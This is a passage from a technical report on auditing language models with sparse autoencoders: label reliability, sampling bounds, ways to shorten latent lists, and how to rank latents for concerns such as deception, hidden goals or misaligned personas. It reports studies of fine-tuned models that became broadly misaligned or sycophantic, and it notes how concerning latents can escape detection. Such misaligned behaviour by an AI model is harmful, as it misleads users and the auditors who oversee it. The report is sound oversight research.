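For this test it is 0.016. A 16K dictionary for the same layer averaged 0.820 over five runs, so the gain from having four times as many latents is only just large enough to detect with a single run of each. The setup can matter as much as width. The same 16K dictionary scored 0.790 in a reduced version of the benchmark, which used 200 latents instead of 1,000.

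An auditor relies on individual labels, whose scores are much noisier than the average. With 14 test texts, one wrong prediction changes the score by 0.07. If a label gives the right answer on 84% of texts, and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score is:

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 14) ≈ 0.10

Two labels of equal quality could easily score 0.71 and 0.93 on a test of 14 texts. A label that is right only 81% of the time would still get a perfect score in 5% of such tests. With 100 texts, the standard deviation of the score falls to 0.04.

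Cutting the test from 200 passages to 14 would reduce the cost of scoring labels for 12 million latents with GPT-4.1 from $1 million to about $70,000, if cost is proportional to the number of passages. An auditor could use the short test on every label and the long one on labels that affect the conclusions. Scoring a random 1,000 labels is enough if the auditor only needs to know their average quality.

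### Controls with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the partly random dictionaries described earlier scored 0.87 on the label test, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. They ran the comparison once, using 200 latents from each dictionary and 100 balanced test texts per latent.

This result is less damaging than it first appears, because the control that came closest to full training still left considerable room for learning. Its encoder trained as usual, and its decoder directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

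The label test does not use the decoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained dictionary, so that each latent fired on the same text but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The label score stayed at 0.790, but the score on a test that edits the model's answers by changing latents fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An auditor therefore can't use a label score to determine what a latent contributes to the model.

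Fixing the encoder is a stricter control, because random directions then determine when the latents fire, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the latents in such a dictionary still had label scores above 0.7. In Chanin's version, with random weights and a threshold chosen to match the original L0, the average score was 0.694, slightly below the 0.71 from always answering "none". Most random directions have no firing pattern that a model can describe, but a sizeable minority do.

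This minority of convincing random latents is a problem for an auditor because a latent can receive an alarming label by accident, and a longer list tends to contain more of these accidents. If one harmless latent in 100,000 received a convincing label about deceiving users, a list of 12 million would contain 120 such latents.

### Labels say little about a latent's effect

Some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that leads Gemma 2 9B to produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because it fires on many kinds of text in which such a word might come next. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to describe by their effects than latents with high scores. An auditor who discarded latents with poor labels could lose some that directly influence the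 model's output.

Dictionaries with better labels are only somewhat better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries for three models and compared each dictionary's label score with how well its latents steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so in a random pair of these dictionaries, the one with the higher label score is better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

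Wang and colleagues then chose the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering with these worked much better, but the correlation between steering and label scores disappeared. All 90 dictionaries were 16K wide, so the study does not show whether the relationship changes in wider ones.

### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor who can't afford a full reading can draw latents at random and examine only those. Suppose for now that the reader recognises a concerning latent on sight. If a share p of the latents is concerning, the chance that n random draws miss all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

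p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 3,000 latents contains no concerning ones, the 95% upper bound on the share that are concerning is 0.1%. A list of 12 million could therefore still contain up to about 12,000 concerning latents. If it did contain 12,000, about one in 20 samples of this size would include none of them.

| Latents read, none concerning | Concerning latents that could remain | Cost at the GPT-4.1 rate | Time for one person |
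|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120,000 | $28 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | $280 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | $2,800 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 120 | $28,000 | 2.5 years |
| 3,000,000 | 10 | $280,000 | 25 years |

A sample of 3,000 is enough to show that concerning latents are not common, which is useful if an auditor suspects that training has changed the model broadly. It provides almost no evidence about a concern that occupies only a handful of latents. Finding one concerning latent in the sample proves that they exist and raises the upper bound on their share to about 4.7/n, which is 19,000 latents when the sample size n is 3,000.

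None of these bounds covers concepts that the dictionary lacks.

### How splitting changes the odds

An auditor looking for one particular concern can turn the calculation around. Suppose k latents represent the concern and the auditor reads a fraction f of the list, chosen at random. The chance of missing all k is about (1 − f)^k, so finding at least one with 95% probability requires:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

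| Latents for the concern | Share of the list to read | Latents to read out of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 11.4 million |
| 3 | 63% | 7.6 million |
| 11 | 24% | 2.9 million |
| 100 | 3% | 350,000 |

Splitting one latent into eleven cuts the reading by three quarters if the list stays the same length. But concepts usually split because the dictionary is wider, which also lengthens the list. The San Francisco concept went from one latent among about 1.0 million live ones to eleven among about 12 million, so the chance of hitting one in a single random draw stayed at about one in a million.

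To be 95% sure of finding at least one San Francisco latent, an auditor would have to read about 1 million latents in the narrow dictionary and 2.9 million in the wide one. The odds on each draw are similar, but the narrow dictionary requires less reading because it is short enough to read almost to the end. Most concepts split less than San Francisco did, and if a concept still has only one latent in the wider dictionary, the reading needed to find it grows in proportion to the dictionary's size.

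An auditor also learns less from a hit after a latent splits. The single latent in the narrow dictionary would show the auditor a broad range of cases, while one of the eleven latents it splits into might show only one kind.

### Whether the reader would notice

All of these figures depend on a reader recognising a concerning latent on sight. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined the easier question of whether people can see any pattern in a latent's examples. They looked at five short texts at a time, four of which activated the latent, and tried to pick out the one that did not. Across 56 latents from a small language model, they succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents, but below 30% on one in seven.

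Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores were mostly lower than the human scores but had a rank correlation of 0.85 with them. This supports using models as readers, at least for seeing patterns. It is harder to recognise that a pattern is a cause for concern. A latent that captures a fragment of a deception concept and fires only on false claims about test results could look like an ordinary latent for software testing, especially if most of its examples come from web text.

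If a reader recognises a concerning latent with probability r, the upper bound on the share of concerning latents is about 3/(rn). After a clean sample of 3,000, up to 24,000 concerning latents could remain in the list if the reader recognises half of them, compared with 12,000 if the reader recognises every one. At a recognition rate of 10%, the upper bound is 120,000.

Splitting can then make even a complete reading less reliable. Suppose a reader would recognise a single broad latent 80% of the time, but each of the eleven fragments it splits into only 10% of the time. If the eleven judgements were independent, a reader who read every fragment would recognise at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^11, or 69%. The true figure is probably lower, because a reader who finds one fragment innocuous is likely to find the others innocuous for the same reason.

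An auditor can estimate r by mixing latents already known to respond to the concern into the reading list without telling the reader. If the reader notices 13 out of 20, the estimate is 65%. This is probably too high for latents still unfound, because the known ones were clear enough for someone to identify.

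## Ways to shorten the list of latents

An auditor who doesn't have time to read millions of latents can train a dictionary that puts general latents first or contains fewer redundant ones. With an existing dictionary, the auditor can filter the latents before reading them, or read related ones together. Most of these methods favour latents that are common, influential or easy to describe. A latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour may be none of these, so the auditor has to weigh the time each method saves against the chance of missing such a latent.

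### Nested dictionaries

A nested dictionary, also called a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order. Its first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the errors of all the groups:

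loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first and smallest group, and x̂ₙ is the reconstruction from the whole dictionary. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five nested groups, with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training pushes them towards concepts that are useful on many tokens.

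The nested loss also discourages absorption. In the earlier example, a parent concept with direction u occurs alone on 40% of tokens and with a child, direction v, on another 10%. Suppose the first group has a latent for the parent but not for the child, and a sparsity penalty with weight λ applies. If the parent latent fires at 1 − δ instead of 1 when the child is present, the penalty falls by 0.1λδ. But the first group then reconstructs u + v as (1 − δ)u, which raises its average error by 0.1δ². The sum of the penalty and the error is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the parent latent still fires at 0.9 when the child is present, whereas under the ordinary loss it would not fire at all.

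In Gemma, with an average of 40 active latents, first-letter absorption was 0.49 in an ordinary dictionary and 0.05 in a nested dictionary of the same width. The nested dictionary used one latent per letter, compared with an average of three in the ordinary one. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues found that the nested design did best on five of their eight measures at typical values of L0.

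At a minute per latent, one person could read the first 2,048 latents in 34 hours, compared with about 1,090 hours for all 65,536. But by the frequency rule, a group that size would mostly contain concepts that occur at least once in 2,000 tokens. The latent for a rare concern would probably be among the last 34,816. The auditor would find it early only if a general latent, such as one for deception, led to it. Nested training does not provide that link, because it orders the latents without recording which specific ones belong under which general one.

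This training may impose the hierarchy, because developers choose the number and sizes of the groups in advance, whether or not the model's concepts come in five levels. Bussmann and colleagues recovered the correct hierarchy from artificial data, but they had built that data as a tree. On models trained only on board games, where the state of the board supplies known concepts, the nested design had no clear advantage. Using three groups made the reconstruction better at preserving the model's predictions but worsened absorption, while using ten reduced absorption slightly but worsened predictions and label scores. Lower absorption is useful to an auditor even if the levels are artificial, but a latent's position in the dictionary is not evidence that the model treats its concept as general.

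*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares nested dictionaries with another hierarchical approach, based on matching pursuit. This algorithm picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. The latents on each token therefore have an order, but the auditor doesn't get a general group to read first.

### Distilling a small core

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find a much smaller set of important latents by repeating four steps:

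1. Train a nested dictionary of 65,000 latents. The first round uses an existing one from SAEBench.
2. Take the latents in the smallest group, plus any kept from the previous round. On each token, multiply the latent's strength by the slope of the model's prediction error along its decoder direction. This estimates how much the latent affects the prediction.
3. Score each latent by a high percentile of these estimates across tokens, such as the 99th. Keep the smallest set of latents that makes up 90% of the total score.
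4. Freeze the encoder directions of those latents, reset everything else and train again.

After seven rounds of training, 197 latents had passed the selection in both of the last two rounds. When a new dictionary was built around these 197, they stayed in use as training continued, whereas a random set of the same size fell almost entirely out of use. The new dictionaries had less absorption than ordinary nested ones, but their label scores fell sharply at the lowest values of L0.

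The core is a poor shortlist for an audit because the scoring rule excludes rare latents. If a latent fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, the 99th percentile of its estimates is zero, however strongly it affects the prediction when it fires. Latents outside the smallest group are not candidates for the core. A latent's meaning can also still change somewhat after its encoder direction is frozen, because its threshold and decoder direction can change in the next round.

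### Training for the model's output

Ordinary training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing any variation in the activations, including variation the model ignores. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) instead inserts the reconstruction into GPT-2 Small and runs the remaining layers. The loss is the difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones, plus a sparsity penalty.

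Dictionaries trained on this loss alone kept the model's predictions similar but produced quite different activations in later layers, and their latents varied a lot between training runs. Braun and colleagues therefore also tested a version that penalises differences in the later activations. The table compares this version with ordinary dictionaries that harm the model's predictions by a similar amount.

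| Layer | Live latents, ordinary | Live latents, output-trained | L0, ordinary | L0, output-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41,000 | 18,000 | 74 | 36 |
| 6 | 26,000 | 15,000 | 69 | 37 |
| 10 | 33,000 | 25,000 | 163 | 70 |

The list of latents to read is 56% shorter at layer 2 but only 24% shorter at layer 10. The labels scored at least as well as those for the ordinary dictionaries.

Some of the saving comes from ignoring inert directions. The one described earlier took up 593 latents in the ordinary dictionary for layer 10 but only two in the output-trained one. Of the 30 directions with the most variation at that layer, it had the least effect on the model's predictions.

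The output-trained dictionaries also seem to split some concepts less. At layer 6, the ordinary dictionary had 67 latents in a region for predicting words that open a new sentence, such as "Moreover", and the output-trained one had three. But for the marker that separates documents, the output-trained dictionary had 48 latents and the ordinary one had two.

Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) got most of the improvement in predictions with less compute by training normally and using the output-based loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20 to 50% of the gap between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. Results on other SAEBench measures were mixed, and there is less reason to expect a shorter list, because ordinary training has already determined most of the latents before the loss changes.

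An output-based loss could remove a latent that an auditor needs. Suppose a model can recognise when someone is testing it, but this doesn't affect its predictions on ordinary web text. The loss gives no reward for a latent that represents this recognition. Penalising differences in later activations helps somewhat, because it rewards keeping information that later layers still carry. But this reward is also averaged over ordinary text, so a concept that is rare there has very little effect on it. The live counts in the table don't show whether such latents are lost, because Braun and colleagues used only 500,000 tokens to decide which latents were alive, too few to catch many of the rare ones.

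### Keeping latents that recur across training runs

SAEs start training from random values, so two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different latents. A stability filter keeps the latents that recur across SAEs and discards the rest before labeling.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) measured the savings and losses on Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structure. They used three dictionaries of 2,048 latents each, with different random starting values. They matched each latent in the first dictionary to one in each of the others, and defined its stability as its average cosine similarity to those two matches.

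They then ran the odd-one-out test described earlier on 141 fairly rare latents, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 stretches of protein instead of texts. A latent passed if Claude was right at least half the time. The filter would have limited the test to latents with a stability of at least 0.5.

| Latents tested | Number | Passed | Passed, for functional sites | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
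| All | 141 | 17 | 5 | $28.76 | $1.69 |
| Stable | 17 | 9 | 1 | $2.94 | $0.33 |
| Mostly one amino acid | 25 | 14 | 4 | not measured | not measured |

The filter cut the price per find by a factor of 5.2 but removed eight of the 17 finds. Part of the saving came because Claude gave shorter answers about stable latents. The size of the saving is also uncertain because there were so few latents, and the 95% interval for the reduction in requests per find is 2.2 to 8.5 times.

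The filter discarded some kinds of latents more often than others. It discarded four of the five finds for functional sites, where a protein binds another substance or carries out a reaction, including all three for zinc-binding sites. It kept six of the seven finds that respond, at least weakly, to many occurrences of one amino acid, but only three of the ten that respond to an amino acid in particular contexts. A latent for deception in one kind of situation would be more like the context-specific latents, although results from a protein model may not carry over to language.

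The simpler filter in the last row of the table keeps a latent if at least half of its firings are on the same amino acid. It needs only one dictionary and lost just three finds. Jedryszek and Crook caution that they thought of it after seeing the results on these same latents. Claude also relied heavily on amino-acid identity in the test, so the filter and the test may select the same latents. The closest equivalent in a language model would select latents that fire on a single word, which is a doubtful way to look for hidden goals.

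The $2.94 excludes the cost of training two more dictionaries, which Jedryszek and Crook think would exceed the $28.76 for testing every latent. The filter saves more on longer lists. They estimate that testing all 2,048 latents would cost about $420 without it and $43 with it. The extra runs can reuse the stored activations, but each one repeats the full SAE training, and the computation this takes also grows with width.

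### What unstable latents contain

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied stability on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5% of them. Dropping only the least stable group would shorten the list by about a tenth, and keeping only the most stable group would roughly halve it.

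Most of what the unstable latents contain looks unimportant. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, and 39% of their well-scoring labels mention a substring, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Training for longer reduced the share of unstable latents to about 8%, where it levelled off.

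Stability across runs can also help identify latents that score well on label tests but reflect nothing the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still had high label scores, but very few recurred across runs.

However, unstable latents may still reflect real structure in the model. Together, they spanned fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they spanned was similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 directions lay in a single plane. SAEs found the plane reliably but divided it up differently each time, so individual latents in it recurred only about 25% of the time. An auditor might therefore examine the unstable latents as a group instead of discarding them. This may not work for every concern, since Jedryszek and Crook looked for a shared subspace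 around five latents for functional motifs and found no evidence of one.

A strict stability filter is also likely to remove the latents for the rarest concepts in a dictionary. Suppose a concept is rare enough to have only an even chance of getting a latent. If the random starting values determine whether it gets one, that latent would recur in only about half of the other runs. But concepts this rare are the main reason to use a wide dictionary.

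Extra runs can also be used to make the list more complete. If each run had an independent 50% chance of including a concept, five runs together would include it 97% of the time, but the auditor would have to read every distinct latent from all five. Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined the most stable latents from several runs into a dictionary of the original width. After brief retraining, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, and its average label score was 0.85, compared with 0.82. Some of its latents became less stable during the retraining, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

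### Reading families together

Grouping keeps every latent but lets the auditor read related ones as a single item. Bussmann and colleagues build family trees from SAEs of increasing width. They link a latent in a wider dictionary to a parent in a narrower one if the pair scores above 0.6. The score is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations on the tokens where the possible child fires, multiplied by the ratio of the child's highest activation to the parent's.

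The parent latent comes from a narrower dictionary, so it often still fires on cases that more specific latents have absorbed in the wider one. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had a latent for female words. The corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents.

If 12 million latents fell into families of 11, like the San Francisco latents, there would be about 1.1 million families. Labelling and scoring each family once at the GPT-4.1 rate would cost about $100,000 instead of $1.1 million. Most families are probably smaller than 11, which would reduce the saving.

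A family label can also hide an unusual member. If one latent accounts for 1% of its family's firings and the labelling model is given 40 examples drawn at random from the whole family, there is a 67% chance that none come from that latent. Taking four examples from each of the 11 latents avoids this and requires only 44 examples. Bussmann and colleagues also attach each latent only to its closest parent, to keep the trees simple, so a latent for deceptive comments in computer code might appear under code and not under deception.

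Grouping latents shortens the list less when the dictionary already has little redundancy. Bussmann and colleagues repeated the earlier test in which a small second SAE describes the decoder directions of a larger one. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in an ordinary dictionary's directions but only 42% in a nested dictionary's. An auditor who groups the latents of a nested dictionary therefore can't count on getting the full reduction from both methods.

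### Description length

A dictionary's description length is the number of bits needed to describe an activation with it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary with the shortest description at a given level of accuracy. For each token, the description has to name the active latents and give their strengths, which takes at most about:

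bits per token = L0 × (B + log₂ M)

Here M is the width and B is the number of bits for each strength. An existing GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Listing all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits but would be more accurate.

Unlike L0, this measure penalises extreme width. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but identifying the active latent would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, the result of multiplying B and log₂ M instead of adding them. They also compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, while wider and sparser ones had latents close to whole digits.

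A shorter description doesn't always make the audit shorter, because doubling the width adds only one bit per active latent to the description but doubles the number of latents to read if they are all alive.

| Width | Bits to name a latent | Bits per token at L0 = 100, B = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 14 | 2,100 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 2,700 |
| 33,554,432 | 25 | 3,200 |

If the million-latent dictionary needed only 70 active latents to match the accuracy of the narrowest one, its description would take 1,890 bits. That is 10% fewer than the narrowest dictionary needs, but the list of latents is 64 times as long. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that a full description must also include the dictionary itself, but they ignore this part because the sender transmits it only once and it becomes negligible over enough tokens. An auditor also has to read the dictionary only once, but reading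 it is most of the auditor's work.

Minimizing description length can discourage some needless splitting. Suppose that two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens, and that description length counts only the bits needed to record which latents fire. Using one latent for each concept takes 0.94 bits per token. Adding a third latent for the combination, so that only one latent ever fires at a time, always lowers L0. This third latent raises the description length slightly, to 0.95 bits, if the concepts are independent, but lowers it to 0.69 bits if they occur together on 8% of tokens.

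Choosing the shortest description discourages absorption only if the dictionary has a tree structure. Suppose a parent feature occurs on half of all tokens, and its child occurs on 10% of all tokens, always alongside the parent. Recording each latent separately takes 1.47 bits per token if the parent latent fires whenever its feature occurs, and 1.44 if the child latent absorbs it. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, where a child can fire only if its parent does, so the child needs recording only when the parent fires. This takes 1.36 bits without absorption, so the shortest description is now the one where the parent latent fires on every token that contains its feature.

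None of these methods prevents the loss of a rare latent. A latent that fires once in 12 million tokens adds about two millionths of a bit per token to the description length, and removing it barely changes the average error. An auditor who chooses between dictionaries by description length therefore has almost no reason to prefer the one that contains it.

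## Searching a wide dictionary for one concern

An auditor searching for one concern can have a program score every latent for relevance and then read only the highest-scoring ones, so a wider dictionary adds little reading. But it has more irrelevant latents that score well by chance, and it may split the concern among latents that each score too low to be read.

### Ways to build a shortlist

The simplest method is to run one prompt that evokes the concern and look at the latents that fire most strongly. Templeton and colleagues mostly started this way because their dictionaries were too large to inspect in full. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest latents in the widest dictionary included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. But on many prompts, the strongest latents respond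 to punctuation, syntax or particular words unrelated to the concern.

The contrastive method removes many of these, because the auditor keeps only latents that fire on texts that involve the concern and not on similar texts without it. Templeton and colleagues had Claude write some of the texts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. In one case they trained a linear classifier on latent activity from secure and vulnerable code, and this helped them find a latent for security flaws. When they amplified that latent, Claude wrote code with a memory bug.

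A text search over the labels needs no example texts, but it fails when a label is wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested how well single latents in a dictionary of 131K for Gemma 2 9B detect known concepts. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. One latent detected Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another detected the United Kingdom with an AUC of 0.978, but its label described professional roles, locations and organisations.

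An auditor can also search by the words a latent makes the model more likely to write. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) find these words from the weights alone by comparing a latent's decoder direction with the direction for each output token. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents pointed to a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust". That share was lower in the middle layers, and it depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples. This search would miss a concern that has no characteristic vocabulary.

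If training may have caused the problem, the auditor can rank latents by how much their activity changed between two versions of the model. This method, called model diffing, needs no description of the concern. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) reports that a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models together, detected side effects of fine-tuning from general text, without the fine-tuning data. Narrow fine-tuning causes subtle changes that are harder to detect, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes existing crosscoders as too insensitive to them.

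Some apparent differences between models also come from the dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 crosscoder study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many mixed several concepts. The same gap appeared on artificial data with 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 concepts. A dictionary that is too narrow may therefore produce some of these exclusive latents, although the test changed the number of concepts as well as the width.

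The remaining method ranks latents by their estimated effect on a particular output. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for the Los Angeles Lakers, California and Los Angeles area codes helped produce the answer, Sacramento, but ranked 70th, 97th and 162nd by activation strength. Eight of the ten latents with the highest estimated effect were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most, compared with three of the ten most strongly active latents. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

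| Ranking | What the auditor needs beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strength on one prompt | a prompt that evokes the concern | finds latents for wording and syntax |
| Contrast between prompts | texts with and without the concern | finds anything else that differs between the texts |
| Label search | words for the concern and a label for every latent | misses latents with wrong labels |
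| Change between models | a version from before the suspected change | finds harmless changes too |
| Effect on an output | examples of the behaviour and of its absence | misses a concern that has not affected the output |

### How OpenAI ranks latents by effect

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a version of this ranking for dictionaries of about 2 million latents. An earlier OpenAI investigation of misaligned personas had ranked latents by how much they changed between two models, but the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour. The newer method needs only one model:

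1. Choose prompts on which the model sometimes shows the behaviour and sometimes does not. For each prompt, sample one completion of each kind.
2. For each completion, calculate the gradient g, which gives the effect of a small change in the prompt's activations on the completion's log-loss. A lower log-loss means that the model finds the completion more likely.
3. Use the gradient to score every latent at every token of the prompt.
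4. Average the scores over tokens, subtract the score for the harmless completion from the score for the problematic one, and average over all the pairs.
5. Keep the 100 latents with the largest differences and steer with each of them.

The score in the third step is:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, a is the activation on that token, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The score estimates how much the log-loss would rise if the activation's component along d were set to its average.

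Suppose this component is 3 on one token and 1 on average, and that g · d is −0.2 for the problematic completion. The score is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, so the direction makes that completion more likely. If g · d is 0.1 for the harmless completion, the score is −0.2. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activation is the same and the difference of 0.6 between the scores comes entirely from the gradients.

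The gradient estimate makes a search of this size practical. With 35 pairs of completions and 2 million latents, removing each latent in turn would take about 140 million runs of the model. The estimate takes 70 gradient calculations, one per completion, plus simple multiplication for each latent.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of completions to test the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after developers fine-tuned it to give inaccurate health information. Many of the top 100 latents pointed towards words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker". They used 148 pairs in a second test, on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. In both tests, the method's top 100 latents included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 latents that differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

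The same latent ranked first by effect in both tests. Amplifying it in an aligned model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activate this latent most strongly as long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary, so an auditor who searched such labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would not have found it.

The formula is an approximation that works only if the gradient stays roughly constant as the component returns to its average. If the effect has levelled off, the gradient may be close to zero even though removing the component entirely would matter. The method also needs completions that show the behaviour, so it can't find a hidden goal that the model has not yet acted on.

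The formula uses only a latent's decoder direction, not whether the latent fires. Latents with similar directions therefore get similar scores, which helps an auditor find the fragments of a split concept together. But in a wider dictionary, one heavily split concept could take up many of the 100 places.

### Chance hits

When an auditor scores millions of latents, some irrelevant ones will score highly by chance. If each irrelevant latent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, the expected number of false hits is the number of irrelevant latents divided by 10,000.

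An auditor can reduce the number of irrelevant latents by comparing pairs of texts, one with the concern and one without, and keeping only the latents that are more active on the text with the concern in every pair. An irrelevant latent that is equally likely to be more active on either text passes n pairs with probability 1/2ⁿ.

| Latents scored | False hits at 1 in 10,000 | Pairs needed for about one false hit or fewer |
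|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2 | 14 |
| 2.1 million | 210 | 21 |
| 12 million | 1,200 | 24 |

Each doubling of the dictionary requires only one more pair, so width alone is not a serious obstacle if examples are easy to collect. But if absorption makes a relevant latent miss 20% of cases at random, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 24 pairs, so an auditor would need to allow some misses and collect more pairs to compensate.

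Keeping only a fixed number of top-ranked latents, such as 100, hides this problem without solving it. If 210 irrelevant latents pass the threshold, a relevant one that only just passes will probably rank below the top 100, where the auditor won't see it.

Statisticians have methods for limiting the share of false hits in a shortlist. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) defines the false discovery rate as the expected share of false discoveries among the variables selected. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied the knockoff method to latents for film review sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model.

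The method gives each latent an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about sentiment. A classifier trained on all the latents and their copies then assigns a weight to each. The method selects latents whose weight exceeds their copy's by a wide enough margin. It estimates the error rate from how often a copy's weight exceeds the original's by at least that margin. With a target error rate of 10%, it selected 129 of 512 latents, of which, on average, at most about 13 should be false selections.

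The test does not establish that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which is how Enkhbayar describes them. A latent passes only if it adds information beyond the other latents, so two fragments of one concept that carry the same information can both fail. The guarantee also depends on assuming that latent activity is normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when latents are usually inactive.

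The method would be hard to apply to a wide dictionary because it needs more labelled examples than latents. Enkhbayar had 4,096 sentences for 32,768 latents, and therefore tested only the 512 most active ones. A dictionary with 2.1 million latents would require more than 2.1 million labelled examples. Testing only the most active latents avoids this requirement but could exclude the latent for a rare concern.

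### Checking a shortlist on new texts

An easier way to guard against chance hits is to rank the latents on some of the examples and check the shortlist on the rest. If 1,200 irrelevant latents pass the first threshold and each has a 1% chance of passing the second test, only about 12 should remain. The second test can be this lenient because it covers a few thousand latents instead of 12 million.

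New texts from the same source don't help if the texts with the concern also differ from the others in some irrelevant way. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Another latent, labelled as responding to mathematical or programming notation, sorted news articles by topic with an AUC of about 0.99. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to differences in text length.

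Texts of a different kind are a harder test of a latent. In the same study, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but on texts translated into French its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase. An auditor looking for deception could build the shortlist from conversations, then check it on computer code or another language, in case some of the latents detect only one form of deception.

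### Steering as a check

Steering tests whether a latent can affect behaviour, which comparing texts cannot establish. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suppressed each shortlisted latent in the misaligned model and amplified it in an aligned one, then had GPT-5 grade the answers. Suppression is more relevant to an audit, because showing that an amplified latent can cause misaligned answers does not show that the misaligned model produced them that way.

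Steering with a latent can change a model's answers even when the latent has nothing to do with the concern. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore compared their results with the typical effect of random latents. Some irrelevant latents will still pass this control. If 5% of random latents exceed the cutoff, steering with 100 irrelevant ones would produce about five false positives.

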